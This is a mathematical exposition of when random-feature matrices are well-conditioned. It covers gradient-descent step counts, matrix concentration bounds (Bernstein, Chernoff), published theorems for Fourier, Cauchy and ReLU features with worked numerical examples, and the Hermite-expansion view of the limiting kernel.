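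Write κ for s_max/s_min and take τ = 1/s_max². In the weakest direction, each step multiplies the squared training error by (1 − 1/κ²)². Since 1 − x is at most exp(−x), about

½κ² log(1/ε)

steps from zero reduce the squared training error to a fraction ε of its initial value, whatever the labels. The step count thus grows with κ², the condition number of K_N. Sarkar, Khare and Srivastava (2026), in *Moment Bounds for Condition Numbers and Singular Values*, prove a looser upper bound of κ² log(1/ε) + 1. They also show that the worst starting point requires at least ½(κ² − 1) log(1/ε) steps, so gradient descent with this step size cannot avoid the dependence on κ².

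For the two neighbours, κ² is 199. Starting from zero, gradient descent fits the equal labels exactly in one step but takes 458 steps to reduce the squared error on the opposite labels to 1%. The best fixed step size for unknown labels is τ = 1, just below the limit of 1.005. With this step size, the opposite labels take 230 steps instead of 458, but the equal labels also take 230 because their error changes sign at every step and shrinks by only 1%.

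κ need not be large in big problems. Sarkar and colleagues show that the expected step count stays bounded as m and N grow if the matrix's rows are independent Gaussian vectors with a well-conditioned covariance and N/m tends to a limit other than 1. The count also depends on the algorithm. Conjugate gradients, another iterative method, takes on the order of κ steps instead of κ².

### Which quantity does which job

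| Quantity | What it determines | If every feature is 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Whether s_min is positive | Whether all labels have an exact fit | No change |
| 1/s_min | Largest change in the coefficients per unit change in the labels | 10 times smaller |
| 1/s_max | Smallest such change for the minimum-norm fit | 10 times smaller |
| s_max/s_min | Worst relative error in the coefficients, and worst-case number of gradient-descent steps | No change |

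The last column shows why s_min has to be interpreted relative to the scale of the features. Multiplying all features by 10 makes the noise in the coefficients 10 times smaller but doesn't change the fitted function, so the noise in its predictions stays the same. The step size must also fall by a factor of 100 for gradient descent to make the same progress. For Fourier features, dividing AA* by N fixes the scale, because the eigenvalues of K_N then average exactly 1.

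### How often the worst case occurs

Whether a weak direction does harm depends on how much of the labels lies along it. Arora, Du and colleagues measured this for real data in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019). They trained the first layer of a ReLU network and kept the second fixed, the reverse of a random-feature model. But they proved that if the network is extremely wide and its initial weights are small, its training error closely follows the least-squares formula, with a kernel matrix specific to this network. They then computed the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of that matrix for two classes of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and two classes of CIFAR.

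The eigenvalues fell quickly. The true labels lay mostly along the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random labels spread almost evenly over all the eigenvectors, so the networks fitted the true labels faster. When Arora and colleagues used the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue as the labels, training was very slow, as the formula predicts. Training speed therefore depended on the labels as well as the matrix. In the two-neighbour example, too, a smooth target gives the neighbours nearly equal labels, and they get opposite labels only if the target changes sharply between them or the labels are noisy.

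In numerical analysis, noiseless labels satisfy the discrete Picard condition if their components y_i decay, on average, faster than the singular values s_i (*The Regularization Theory of the Krylov Iterative Solvers*, 2016). The ratios y_i/s_i then shrink in the weak directions. For example, if y_i = s_i² and the noise has standard deviation 0.001 in every direction, then as s_i falls from 1 to 0.01, the noiseless labels' contribution to the coefficients falls from 1 to 0.01, while the noise's contribution grows from about 0.001 to about 0.1. The condition therefore keeps the noiseless labels' contribution small in weak directions, but an interpolator also fits the noise, which in general doesn't satisfy the condition.

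In *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026) reconstructed global maps of sea surface temperature from up to 200 point sensors, using 100 spatial patterns learned from past data. Without regularisation, the error could rise sharply when the number of sensors was close to 100, where the matrix to invert has very small eigenvalues. This happened only if the measurements contained sensor noise or temperature variation outside the 100 patterns. Without either, 100 or more sensors recovered the maps exactly. Small eigenvalues can therefore be harmless, but real measurements usually contain at least one of these disturbances.

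Random features with a smooth activation function also combine a good fit with tiny singular values. According to *Spectral Convergence of Random Feature Method in Multiple Dimensions* (2026), smoother activations approximate more accurately but make the singular values decay faster, and the condition number becomes exponentially large. The main obstacle is then computing the coefficients to high precision.

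### From coefficients to predictions

All these bounds concern the coefficients and the training labels. To get from there to a new input, let φ be the row of feature values at that input. Noise with components e_i along the u_i changes the prediction by

(φv_1)e_1/s_1 + … + (φv_m)e_m/s_m.

*Double Descent Demystified* derives this sum for ordinary linear regression and points out that a term is large only when s_i is small, the noise has a sizeable component along u_i, and the new input's features have a sizeable component along v_i. In tests on real datasets, removing any one of these three conditions reduced or eliminated a sharp peak in test error. For the two neighbours, v_2 is the second feature, whose coefficient is 1.41 when the labels are (0.1, −0.1). This feature contributes only 0.1 to the prediction at new inputs where it is about 0.07, but 1.41 where it equals 1.

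The condition number does not reflect this difference. Multiplying the second feature by 14.1 makes the two singular values equal and lowers the condition number from 14.1 to 1. But the fitted function stays the same, because only one pair of coefficients on these two features fits the labels. Predictions are therefore just as sensitive to noise as before.

The risk also depends on the target. Suppose the model has a third feature that is zero at both training inputs, and the target is 5 times this feature. Both labels are zero, so the minimum-norm fit is the zero function. Its risk is 25 times the mean square of the third feature over new inputs, which the singular values of A do not determine. Test-error bounds that use the smallest eigenvalue, such as the one in *On the Role of Optimization in Double Descent* (2021), therefore also need information about the inputs and the target.

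## How many random features make the matrix well-conditioned?

For Fourier features on well-spread inputs, a number of features proportional to m log m makes A well-conditioned with high probability. But the constants in the theorems are large, and adding more features does not help if the limiting kernel matrix K is badly conditioned.

### The theorem for Gaussian data and weights

Chen and Schaeffer (2024), in *Conditioning of random Fourier feature matrices*, the journal version of their 2021 paper, treat the case where the data and the weights are both random. They assume the following:

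- The m inputs are independent Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, with mean zero and variance γ² in each coordinate.
- The N weight vectors are independent Gaussian vectors with mean zero and variance σ² in each coordinate.
- The features are Fourier features.
- N ≥ Cη⁻² m log(2m/δ), where C is a universal constant, at most 4 if m and N both exceed 25.
- √δ · η · (4γ²σ² + 1)^(d/4) ≥ m.

Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every eigenvalue of K_N lies within 3η of 1. The user chooses η, which sets the accuracy, and δ, which sets the risk of failure. The result is useful only for η below 1/3, because otherwise it allows an eigenvalue of zero. For such η, the condition number of K_N is at most (1 + 3η)/(1 − 3η).

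Take 150 samples, η = 0.3, δ = 0.01 and C = 4. The theorem then asks for

N ≥ 4 × (1/0.09) × 150 × log(30,000) ≈ 6,667 × 10.31 ≈ 68,700,

or about 458 features per sample. In return, with probability at least 98%, the eigenvalues of K_N lie between 0.1 and 1.9. The condition number of K_N is then at most 19, and that of A at most 4.4.

Tightening the bounds on the eigenvalues increases N much more than raising the confidence level does. Keeping the eigenvalues between 0.9 and 1.1 requires η = 1/30, which raises N to about 5.6 million. Lowering δ from 0.01 to one in a million, with η still at 0.3, raises N only to about 130,000.

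The last hypothesis makes K close to the identity matrix and does not involve N. It can fail in low dimensions. With γ = σ = 1 and the same η and δ, it holds for 150 samples when d is at least 22. When d = 10, the left-hand side is 1.7, so the theorem doesn't cover even two samples.

### A proof for fixed data

Yu and Schaeffer proved a simpler version in 2025, in which only the weights are random. The inputs can be any fixed points at least Δ apart. The weights follow a multivariate Student's t distribution with scale σ and ν degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped with heavier tails than a Gaussian. It is a Cauchy distribution when ν = 1 and approaches a Gaussian as ν grows. Averaging Fourier features over these weights gives a kernel k(r) that depends only on the distance r between two inputs. The kernel equals 1 at r = 0 and decreases towards zero as r grows. When ν = 1, it is exp(−σr).

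The theorem has two conditions, for η and δ between 0 and 1:

N ≥ Cη⁻² m log(2m/δ) and k(Δ) ≤ η/m.

Under these conditions, every eigenvalue of K_N lies within 2η of 1 with probability at least 1 − δ.

For the proof, let ‖M‖ be the largest absolute value of any eigenvalue of a Hermitian matrix M. No eigenvalue of K_N is further from 1 than ‖K_N − I‖, where I is the identity matrix. Write

K_N − I = (K_N − K) + (K − I).

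K_N − K is the sampling error from using finitely many features. K − I depends on the inputs and the weight distribution. By the triangle inequality, it is enough to show that each matrix has norm at most η.

Let w_ℓ be column ℓ of A. Then K_N is the average of the N matrices w_ℓw_ℓ*, each of which has mean K. So the sampling error K_N − K, multiplied by N, is the sum of the matrices Y_ℓ = w_ℓw_ℓ* − K, which are independent and have mean zero.

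Sums of this kind are the subject of the matrix Bernstein inequality, one of the main tools in *An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015). Suppose that ‖Y_ℓ‖ never exceeds L, and that the averages of the squares Y_ℓ² add up to a matrix of norm at most V. Then ‖ΣY_ℓ‖ ≥ t with probability at most

2m exp(−(t²/2)/(V + Lt/3)).

A bound for L follows from Gershgorin's theorem. It says that every eigenvalue of a matrix lies close to one of the diagonal entries, at a distance no greater than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. To see why, take an eigenvector v with eigenvalue λ, and let v_j be its largest entry in absolute value. Row j of the eigenvalue equation for a matrix M gives

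(λ − M_jj) v_j = Σ M_jk v_k, summed over k ≠ j.

Dividing by v_j leaves ratios v_k/v_j that are at most 1 in absolute value, which proves the claim. The diagonal entries of Y_ℓ are zero, because a Fourier feature has absolute value 1. Each of the m − 1 other entries in a row is at most 1 + k(Δ) in absolute value, so ‖Y_ℓ‖ ≤ m + η.

The squared length of w_ℓ is m, so (w_ℓw_ℓ*)² = m w_ℓw_ℓ*, and the average of Y_ℓ² is mK − K². Gershgorin's theorem also gives ‖K‖ ≤ 1 + η, so the norm of this average is at most m(1 + η) + (1 + η)². V is N times this norm.

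Setting t = Nη in the Bernstein inequality bounds the probability that ‖K_N − K‖ ≥ η by

2m exp(−Nη² / (2[m(1 + η) + (1 + η)² + (m + η)η/3])) ≤ 2m exp(−Nη²/(5m + 9)),

where the last step uses η < 1. If m is at least 9, then 5m + 9 is at most 6m. Taking C = 6 therefore makes Nη²/(5m + 9) at least log(2m/δ), and the probability is at most δ.

The diagonal entries of K − I are zero, and the off-diagonal entries are at most k(Δ) ≤ η/m, because no two inputs are closer than Δ. By Gershgorin's theorem, the distance from K to the identity, ‖K − I‖, is at most (m − 1)η/m, which is less than η. This completes the proof.

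Setting 2η = 0.9 keeps the eigenvalues between 0.1 and 1.9, as before. For 150 samples and δ = 0.01, the theorem then requires about 45,800 features and a similarity of at most 0.003 between any two inputs.

### What more features cannot do

Adding features shrinks only the sampling error K_N − K. The difference K − I stays exactly the same, however large N becomes.

In the earlier example of two inputs 0.14 apart, the condition number of A approaches 14.1 as N grows.

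On average, using finitely many features improves neither the smallest nor the largest eigenvalue over the limit. Let v be a unit eigenvector of K for its smallest eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue of K_N is at most v*K_N v, whose average over the weights is v*Kv, the smallest eigenvalue of K. So for every N, the expected smallest eigenvalue of K_N is at most that of K. By the same argument, the expected largest eigenvalue of K_N is at least that of K.

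When the data are random, so is K, and Chen and Schaeffer need a third step. They write K − I as (K − K̄) + (K̄ − I), where K̄ is the average of K over the data. K̄ − I is easy to bound because all off-diagonal entries of K̄ equal (2γ²σ² + 1)^(−d/2). But K − K̄ is not a sum of independent matrices, because each input affects a whole row and column, so the Bernstein inequality doesn't apply.

They use Markov's inequality instead, by which a nonnegative random quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. K has fewer than m² off-diagonal entries, each with mean square (4γ²σ² + 1)^(−d/2), so the mean of ‖K − K̄‖² is at most m²(4γ²σ² + 1)^(−d/2). Requiring this bound to be at most δη² gives exactly the last hypothesis of their theorem.

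Because of this step, that hypothesis contains √δ rather than a logarithm, and the total failure probability is 2δ, with one δ for the data and one for the weights. Lowering δ from 0.01 to 0.000001 reduces the permitted number of samples by a factor of 100 but less than doubles the required number of features.

### When K is not close to the identity

Both theorems require K to be close to the identity. A more general result shows that K_N has a positive smallest eigenvalue whenever K does. It follows from the matrix Chernoff inequality, which concerns sums of independent positive semidefinite matrices (Hermitian matrices with no negative eigenvalues). *User-friendly tail bounds for sums of random matrices* (2010) recommends this inequality for random matrices with independent columns, and the columns of A are independent once the data are fixed.

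Suppose that no term of the sum has an eigenvalue above L, and that the mean of the sum has smallest eigenvalue μ. For t between 0 and 1, the smallest eigenvalue of the sum is at most (1 − t)μ with probability at most

m exp(−t²μ/(2L)).

For features of absolute value 1, the terms are the matrices w_ℓw_ℓ*. The only nonzero eigenvalue of each is the squared length of its column, so L = m. The sum is N K_N, so μ = N λ_min(K), where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. Making the failure probability at most δ gives

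N ≥ (2/t²) · (m/λ_min(K)) · log(m/δ).

With that many features, λ_min(K_N) exceeds (1 − t)λ_min(K) with probability at least 1 − δ. For example, with 150 samples, λ_min(K) = 0.2, t = 1/2 and δ = 0.01, about 57,700 features keep the smallest eigenvalue of K_N above 0.1.

A similar inequality, with 3 in place of 2, controls the largest eigenvalue λ_max. The eigenvalues of K average exactly 1, so λ_max(K) is at least 1, and N ≥ (3/t²) m log(m/δ) is enough to keep λ_max(K_N) below (1 + t)λ_max(K). Taking t = 1/2 for both ends, the condition number of K_N is less than three times that of K, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, if

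N ≥ 12 (m/λ_min(K)) log(m/δ).

The factor 1/λ_min(K) can greatly overestimate the number of features needed. In the two-input example, λ_min(K) is 0.01, and the Chernoff bound requires about 8,500 features to guarantee that λ_min(K_N) is at least half that value with probability 99%. But λ_min(K_N) is close to half the sample variance of the N angles ⟨x_1 − x_2, ω_k⟩, and about 35 Gaussian draws are enough for the sample variance to be at least half the true variance with the same probability. The bound is loose because it allows for columns that point entirely along the weak direction, and no column comes close to that in this example.

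ReLU features are harder to handle because the Gaussian weights, and therefore the columns, can be arbitrarily long. Becchetti and colleagues discard the rare columns with very large values, show that this reduces λ_min(K) by at most half, and apply the Chernoff inequality to the rest. The data are again fixed and the weights random. For features equal to the sign of ⟨x, ω⟩, which always have absolute value 1, their result requires about 13 (m/λ_min(K)) log(m/δ) features to keep a quarter of λ_min(K). The bound for ReLU features has a larger constant and an extra logarithmic factor.

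With other feature functions, good conditioning can require far more random features than an exact fit does. Becchetti and colleagues consider a single input of length 1 and the features max(0, ⟨x, ω⟩)^q for a whole number q. Any one nonzero feature permits an exact fit, so the chance of failure is only 2^(−N). But the number of features needed to keep K_N above a quarter of K grows exponentially with q, because for large q most of K comes from rare, very large values that a small sample will probably miss.

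### Where the large constant comes from

Much of the 68,700 comes from the way the proof divides up its error allowance. Consider Gaussian data and weights with γ = σ = 1 in 50 dimensions. For 150 samples, K then typically differs from the identity by less than a millionth. The theorem nevertheless allots 0.3 to each of its three error terms, although two of them are practically zero. If the sampling error can use the whole 0.9, the Bernstein inequality asks for only

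N ≥ 2(1 + 0.9/3) × (1/0.81) × 150 × log(30,000) ≈ 5,000.

The equal division accounts for a factor of 9 of the difference, because N grows as 1/η². The remaining factor of about 1.5 comes from rounding the constant up to 4.

Even 5,000 features is probably several times more than needed. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, if the entries of A were independent with mean zero and variance 1, the eigenvalues of K_N would, for large m, fill the interval from (1 − √(m/N))² to (1 + √(m/N))². About 1,050 features would then keep them between 0.1 and 1.9 in a typical draw. The entries of a random Fourier matrix are not independent, but in 50 dimensions their correlations are very weak, so the law should still be a fair guide. With 68,700 features it predicts eigenvalues between about 0.91 and 1.10, far closer to 1 than the theorem guarantees.

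An experiment by Chen and Schaeffer is consistent with this. They drew 150 data samples in 50 dimensions, along with the weights, from a standard Gaussian distribution and estimated the distribution of the singular values over ten trials. The matrix was well-conditioned when N/m scaled logarithmically. For comparison, m log m is about 750 for m = 150.

The growth of N with m/η² is necessary. For Fourier features, an off-diagonal entry of K_N is an average of N independent numbers of absolute value 1, so its mean square is at least 1/N. Summing these mean squares shows that the squared distance of the eigenvalues from 1, averaged over the eigenvalues and the draws, is at least (m − 1)/N. This holds for any inputs and any weight distribution. Only the constant and the logarithm could therefore be improved.

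### Where the logarithm comes from

The logarithm comes from the factor 2m in front of the exponential in the Bernstein inequality. To bring the failure probability down to δ, the exponent must have magnitude log(2m/δ), which is 10.3 in the example.

The factor comes from the method of proof. For a single random number X, the usual way to bound the chance of a large value is to bound the average of exp(θX) for some θ > 0. For a matrix, the corresponding quantity is the exponential of θ times its largest eigenvalue. This is hard to average directly, so the proof uses the sum of exp(θλ) over all m eigenvalues λ instead. That can multiply the bound by m, and bounding the smallest eigenvalue as well doubles it.

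As *Random Matrices, Intrinsic Freeness, and Sharp Non-Asymptotic Inequalities* (2025) explains, whether the general inequality overestimates the norm depends on the matrix. For an m by m diagonal matrix with independent standard Gaussian diagonal entries, the norm is the largest absolute value among those entries. It grows like √(2 log m), so the dimensional factor is necessary. In a symmetric matrix whose entries are all random and independent, the eigenvalues are much more tightly constrained, and the inequality overestimates the norm.

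The logarithm can also be necessary for random features. *User-friendly tail bounds for sums of random matrices* uses the coupon collector's problem to show that the Chernoff inequality needs its dimensional factor. The problem is to find how many random draws it takes to see every one of m equally likely items, and it also arises with Fourier features. If the inputs are at 0, 1, …, m − 1 on a line, and each weight is drawn uniformly from the m frequencies 2πk/m, with k = 0, …, m − 1, then the m possible columns of A are perpendicular to one another and K is exactly the identity. But A has rank m only after every frequency has appeared, which takes about m log m draws. For 150 samples, the average is 839.

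A theorem that removes the logarithm must therefore use some property of the weights or the data beyond K being the identity and the features having absolute value 1.

### A bound without the logarithm

Wang and Zhu (2021), in *Deformed Semicircle Law and Concentration of Nonlinear Random Matrices*, obtain such a bound for real features φ(⟨x, ω⟩). The data are fixed and the weights are standard Gaussian. The function φ must be Lipschitz, meaning that its slope never exceeds some constant λ in absolute value, and φ(g) must have mean zero for a standard Gaussian g. If all inputs have length 1, then

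‖K_N − K‖ ≤ C λ² ‖X‖² (√(m/N) + m/N)

with probability at least 1 − 4 exp(−2m). Here C is an unspecified universal constant, and ‖X‖ is the largest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the inputs. A slightly longer formula covers inputs whose lengths are only close to 1.

The proof uses an ε-net, a finite set of directions that comes close to every direction in m-dimensional space. The number of directions in the net is exponential in m. Because the weights are Gaussian and φ is Lipschitz, the probability that the deviation along any one direction exceeds a large enough multiple of √(m/N) is exponentially small in m. This offsets the size of the net, so a union bound over the net adds a constant factor but no logarithm.

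The mean-zero condition excludes the plain ReLU, whose average at an input of length 1 is about 0.4. Subtracting that average from every feature makes the bound apply. Without the subtraction, the sampling error for perpendicular inputs grows like m/√N instead of √(m/N).

Wang and Zhu also show that the rate √(m/N) is the best possible, up to a constant, when the inputs are nearly perpendicular and m and N/m both grow. In that regime, the distribution of the eigenvalues of (K_N − K)/√(m/N) converges to a fixed limit. For a suitably shifted and scaled cosine, the limit is a semicircle from −2 to 2, so most eigenvalues of K_N − K lie within 2√(m/N) of zero.

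Removing the logarithm introduces the factor ‖X‖². When the inputs have length 1, the squared singular values of X add up to m, and at most d of them are positive, so ‖X‖² is at least m/d. To keep the sampling error at a given level, N must grow with the square of ‖X‖². For 150 samples in 50 dimensions, ‖X‖² is at least 3, which multiplies the required N by at least 9. The logarithm in the earlier example was 10.3, so removing it helps little there, even if the new bound's unknown constant is small. It helps much more when d is as large as m and the inputs are nearly perpendicular.

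Wang and Zhu compare their bound on the smallest eigenvalue with an earlier one, which used a matrix Chernoff argument and required N to be at least of order m log²(m)/λ_min(K). Their bound needs only N of order m when the inputs are nearly perpendicular and φ is nonlinear and satisfies the conditions above.

### Other weights and other data

Heavy-tailed weights do not change the number of features needed. Liao, Needell and Schaeffer (2025), in *Cauchy Random Features for Operator Learning in Sobolev Space*, keep the data fixed and draw every coordinate of each weight vector from a Cauchy distribution of scale s. Their intended application is differential equations, where users choose the input points instead of sampling them. Their separation condition is s ≥ (1/Δ) log(m/η), or equivalently exp(−sΔ) ≤ η/m, and the rest of the proof is as above. The printed theorem has log(m/(2δ)) in the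 condition on N, but its proof requires log(2m/δ), as in Yu and Schaeffer's version.

Chen, Schaeffer and Ward (2022), in *Concentration of Random Feature Matrices in High-Dimensions*, return to random data and random weights. The weights are Gaussian with variance σ². The coordinates of the inputs are independent with variance γ²/d, so the typical length of an input does not grow with the dimension. They need not be Gaussian, as long as their tails are about as light. Besides the usual condition on N, the theorem requires

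d ≥ C₁ log(m/δ) and γ²σ² ≥ 4 log(2m/η),

where C₁ depends on the distribution of the data.

These two conditions replace the single hypothesis that contained √δ. Ignoring constants, Chen and Schaeffer's theorem limits the number of samples to √δ · η · exp(γ²σ²) in high dimensions with this scaling. The newer limit is the smaller of δ exp(d) and η exp(γ²σ²), so the user can reduce the failure probability δ by increasing the dimension without increasing the variances. With 150 samples and η = 0.45, the variance condition requires γσ to be at least about 5.1.

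A theorem in the same paper shows that K_N lies within η of K for fixed inputs and Gaussian weights. For inputs at least Δ apart, the printed condition is σ² ≥ (2/Δ) log(m/η). The Gaussian kernel exp(−σ²Δ²/2) is at most η/m only if σ² ≥ (2/Δ²) log(m/η), so Δ should be squared.

In the table, "separated" means that the inputs are at least some minimum distance apart, and "order" hides a constant factor.

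| Result | Data | Weights | Number of features | Conclusion | Probability at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Schaeffer | Random, Gaussian | Random, Gaussian | 4η⁻² m log(2m/δ) | K_N within 3η of I | 1 − 2δ |
| Chen and colleagues | Random, light-tailed | Random, Gaussian | Order η⁻² m log(2m/δ) | K_N within 2η of I | 1 − 5δ |
| Liao and colleagues | Fixed, separated | Random, Cauchy | 6η⁻² m log(2m/δ) | K_N within 2η of I | 1 − δ |
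| Yu and Schaeffer | Fixed, separated | Random, Student's t | 6η⁻² m log(2m/δ) | K_N within 2η of I | 1 − δ |
| Becchetti and colleagues, sign features | Fixed, λ_min(K) > 0 | Random, Gaussian | 13 (m/λ_min(K)) log(m/δ) | λ_min(K_N) ≥ λ_min(K)/4 | 1 − δ |
| Wang and Zhu | Fixed, length 1, ‖X‖ bounded | Random, Gaussian | Order η⁻² m | K_N within η of K | 1 − 4 exp(−2m) |

When the data are fixed, the stated probability is over the draw of the weights alone. A user who has already collected the data can therefore check how well separated the inputs are and then know how likely a fresh set of weights is to work. When the data are random, the probability also covers the chance of drawing an unlucky dataset, and the theorem gives no separate guarantee for the dataset the user has.

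Chen and colleagues ran experiments with 100 samples and 5,000 features and found condition numbers below 15 once the dimension reached about 10. With weights of standard deviation 3, the matrix was well-conditioned in more than three dimensions. Chen and Schaeffer's theorem guarantees nothing at this size, because with C = 4 and δ = 0.01, 5,000 features correspond to η ≈ 0.89, above the useful limit of 1/3.

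## When is the limiting kernel matrix itself well-conditioned?

The limiting kernel matrix K is well-conditioned when the features change substantially between neighbouring inputs. This depends on the distance between inputs and on the frequency and roughness of the features. The input dimension matters mainly because inputs tend to lie further apart in higher dimensions.

### The closest pair of inputs

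If two inputs are identical, their rows of A are identical for every draw of the weights. K_N is then singular for every N, as is K, and an exact fit exists only if the two labels agree.

Two inputs that nearly coincide make K nearly singular. Suppose that the features have absolute value 1 and the closest two inputs are at distance Δ. Let v be the unit vector with entries 1/√2 and −1/√2 at these two inputs and zeros elsewhere. Then v*Kv = 1 − k(Δ), where k is the kernel as a function of distance, so

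λ_min(K) ≤ 1 − k(Δ),

no matter how well separated the other inputs are. For the Gaussian kernel the right-hand side is at most σ²Δ²/2. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) applies the same argument to the kernel exp(−Δ), for which the limit is Δ.

Collecting more data in a fixed dimension brings the closest pair of inputs together. Among m random inputs in a d-dimensional unit cube, the smallest distance shrinks roughly as m^(−2/d), because there are about m²/2 pairs and each is closer than r with probability of order r^d. With 150 inputs, the closest pair is typically about 0.00004 apart on a line and about 0.4 apart in ten dimensions. For the Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, this makes λ_min(K) at most about 10⁻⁹ on the line. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) uses this crowding to explain why, at a fixed depth, the smallest eigenvalue of a network's neural tangent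 kernel tends to zero as the dataset grows. The neural tangent kernel plays the role of K when gradient descent trains all layers of a very wide network.

### Frequency scale and dimension

A Fourier feature depends on the input only through ⟨x, ω⟩, so doubling every weight has the same effect on K as doubling every distance between inputs. The separation condition of Yu and Schaeffer therefore constrains the product of the weight scale σ and the input separation Δ. For 150 inputs and η = 0.45, it requires σΔ ≥ 3.4 with Gaussian weights and σΔ ≥ 5.8 with Cauchy weights.

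The dimension d affects conditioning through the distances between inputs. Two Gaussian inputs with variance γ² in each coordinate have a squared distance of about 2γ²d, so their similarity is typically about exp(−γ²σ²d). Chen and Schaeffer's theorem therefore requires √δ · η · (4γ²σ² + 1)^(d/4) ≥ m. Only one of the two experiments in their 2021 paper satisfies this condition.

The first experiment uses 100 standard Gaussian inputs in three dimensions and weights of variance 0.1, so (4 × 0.1 + 1)^(3/4) is about 1.29. The theorem is informative only for η below 1/3 and δ below 1/2. The left-hand side is therefore at most about 0.3, and the theorem does not cover even a single sample.

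For Fourier features, K is badly conditioned in this experiment. Two inputs have an average similarity of 0.76, so the largest eigenvalue of K averages at least 76. The known eigenvalues of the Gaussian kernel under Gaussian data imply that the smallest eigenvalue of K averages less than 0.00001. The condition number of K is therefore typically in the millions, and adding features cannot fix this. Chen and Schaeffer describe the system as remaining well-conditioned when N exceeds m, but they rescaled the plotted curves, so the curves show where the condition number peaks but not how large it is.

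The second is the experiment described earlier, with 150 inputs in 50 dimensions. Here (4 + 1)^(50/4) is about 550 million. With η = 0.3 and δ = 0.01, the left-hand side is about 16 million, so the condition holds easily.

### Smooth features in low dimension

The closest pair gives only an upper limit on λ_min(K). With smooth features in low dimension, the true value can be far smaller.

For Fourier features with standard Gaussian weights and inputs spaced 0.14 apart on a line, λ_min(K) is about 0.01 with two inputs. With three, the unit vector v = (1, −2, 1)/√6 gives v*Kv ≈ 0.14⁴/2 ≈ 0.0002, so λ_min(K) is at least about 50 times smaller, although no pair of inputs is closer. This happens because a smooth feature is nearly a straight line over such a short stretch, and the combination (1, −2, 1) cancels straight lines.

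Each further input allows the cancellation of one more power of x. For r + 1 inputs at spacing h, use the binomial coefficients of order r with alternating signs. A feature of frequency ω then contributes |1 − exp(ihω)|^(2r), which is at most (hω)^(2r). Averaging over Gaussian weights and dividing by the squared length of the coefficient vector gives

λ_min(K) ≤ r! (σ²h²/2)^r.

For ten inputs at spacing 0.14 and σ = 1, this is about 3 × 10⁻¹³.

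Cauchy weights instead give the kernel exp(−σ|x − z|), which has a kink at zero distance because very high frequencies are common. For inputs equally spaced a distance h apart, every eigenvalue of K exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where ρ = exp(−σh) is the kernel value for two neighbouring inputs. This bound holds for any number of inputs and equals 0.07 when h = 0.14 and σ = 1.

If the frequencies have an upper limit, a similar argument applies to A itself, whatever the number of features. Suppose that every input lies in [−R, R] and every frequency is at most S in absolute value. The first k terms of its Taylor series approximate each feature to within (SR)^k/k!. These approximations are polynomials with k coefficients, so A lies close to a matrix of rank k, and its singular value number k + 1 is at most √(mN)(SR)^k/k!. The largest singular value is at least √N. Taking k = m − 1 gives

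condition number of A ≥ (m − 1)! / (√m (SR)^(m−1)).

With 20 inputs and SR = 1, the bound is about 3 × 10¹⁶. It stops ruling out a well-conditioned matrix only when SR exceeds roughly m/e, with e ≈ 2.718, so on a fixed interval the range of frequencies has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

Ming and Yu (2025), in *Spectral Convergence of Random Feature Method in One Dimension*, prove a lower bound on the condition number when random features are used to solve second-order differential equations. Their matrix contains derivatives of sines and cosines at the input points. Its condition number grows at least like (M − 3)!/(SR)^(M−3), divided by a factor of order √M, where M is the smaller of the number of points and the number of sine and cosine features. For 20 points, at least ten frequencies, SR = 1 and a typical equation, the bound is about 3 × 10¹³. The proof works for random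 or chosen points, and they explain that its mechanism extends to other smooth activations. They also report an earlier result that the decay of the eigenvalues follows a power law for ReLU features and is exponential for tanh features.

The same near-polynomial behaviour makes the method accurate. Ming and Yu prove that the best approximation error for suitable analytic targets falls exponentially with the number of features. They also analyse a partial remedy for the poor conditioning, which divides the interval into J overlapping patches and gives each patch its own features. The kth singular value of the whole matrix is then comparable to the (k/J)th singular value for a single patch, so the singular values decay much more slowly.

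### The Hermite expansion

For features of the form φ(⟨x, ω⟩), the roughness of φ determines how much of K is close to a multiple of the identity. Take inputs of length 1 and standard Gaussian weights, and let g be a standard Gaussian variable. The normalised Hermite polynomials h_0 = 1, h_1(t) = t, h_2(t) = (t² − 1)/√2, … have one polynomial for each degree. The average of h_j(g)h_k(g) is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. Any φ for which φ(g)² has a finite average can be expanded as

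φ = Σ ζ_k h_k, where ζ_k is the average of φ(g)h_k(g).

For two inputs x and z of length 1, the average of h_j(⟨x, ω⟩)h_k(⟨z, ω⟩) is ⟨x, z⟩^k if j = k, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying out the two expansions therefore gives

K = Σ ζ_k² (XᵀX)^⊙k,

where the columns of X are the inputs and ⊙k means raising each entry to the power k. The diagonal entries of XᵀX are 1, and they stay 1 under any power. The off-diagonal entries are inner products between different inputs. If these are small, high powers make them negligible, and the matrix approaches the identity.

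Let R_ℓ be the sum of ζ_k² over all degrees k above ℓ. Wang and Zhu write σ²_{>ℓ} for this quantity. For nearly perpendicular inputs, K is then close to

K_ℓ = Σ ζ_k² (XᵀX)^⊙k, summed over k ≤ ℓ, plus R_ℓ I.

Ridge regression adds λ to every squared singular value, and the high-degree part of the activation has the same effect. So a ridgeless fit with K is close, at the training inputs, to a ridge fit with a polynomial kernel of degree ℓ. Wang and Zhu call this implicit regularisation.

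Wang and Zhu turn the approximation into a lower bound under two conditions:

- No inner product between different inputs exceeds 1/√2 in absolute value.
- The root of the sum of squared entries of (XᵀX)^⊙(ℓ+1) − I is at most R_ℓ/(4q), where q² is the average of φ(g)⁴.

Then λ_min(K) ≥ ½R_ℓ.

The proof compares K with K_ℓ. Their diagonals agree, and for i ≠ j the entry of K − K_ℓ is the sum of ζ_k²⟨x_i, x_j⟩^k over k > ℓ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its square is at most the sum of ζ_k⁴ times the sum of ⟨x_i, x_j⟩^(2k). The first sum is at most q². The second is a geometric series, which the first condition limits to 2⟨x_i, x_j⟩^(2ℓ+2). Adding up over all pairs and using the second condition gives

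‖K − K_ℓ‖ ≤ √2 q · R_ℓ/(4q) ≈ 0.354 R_ℓ.

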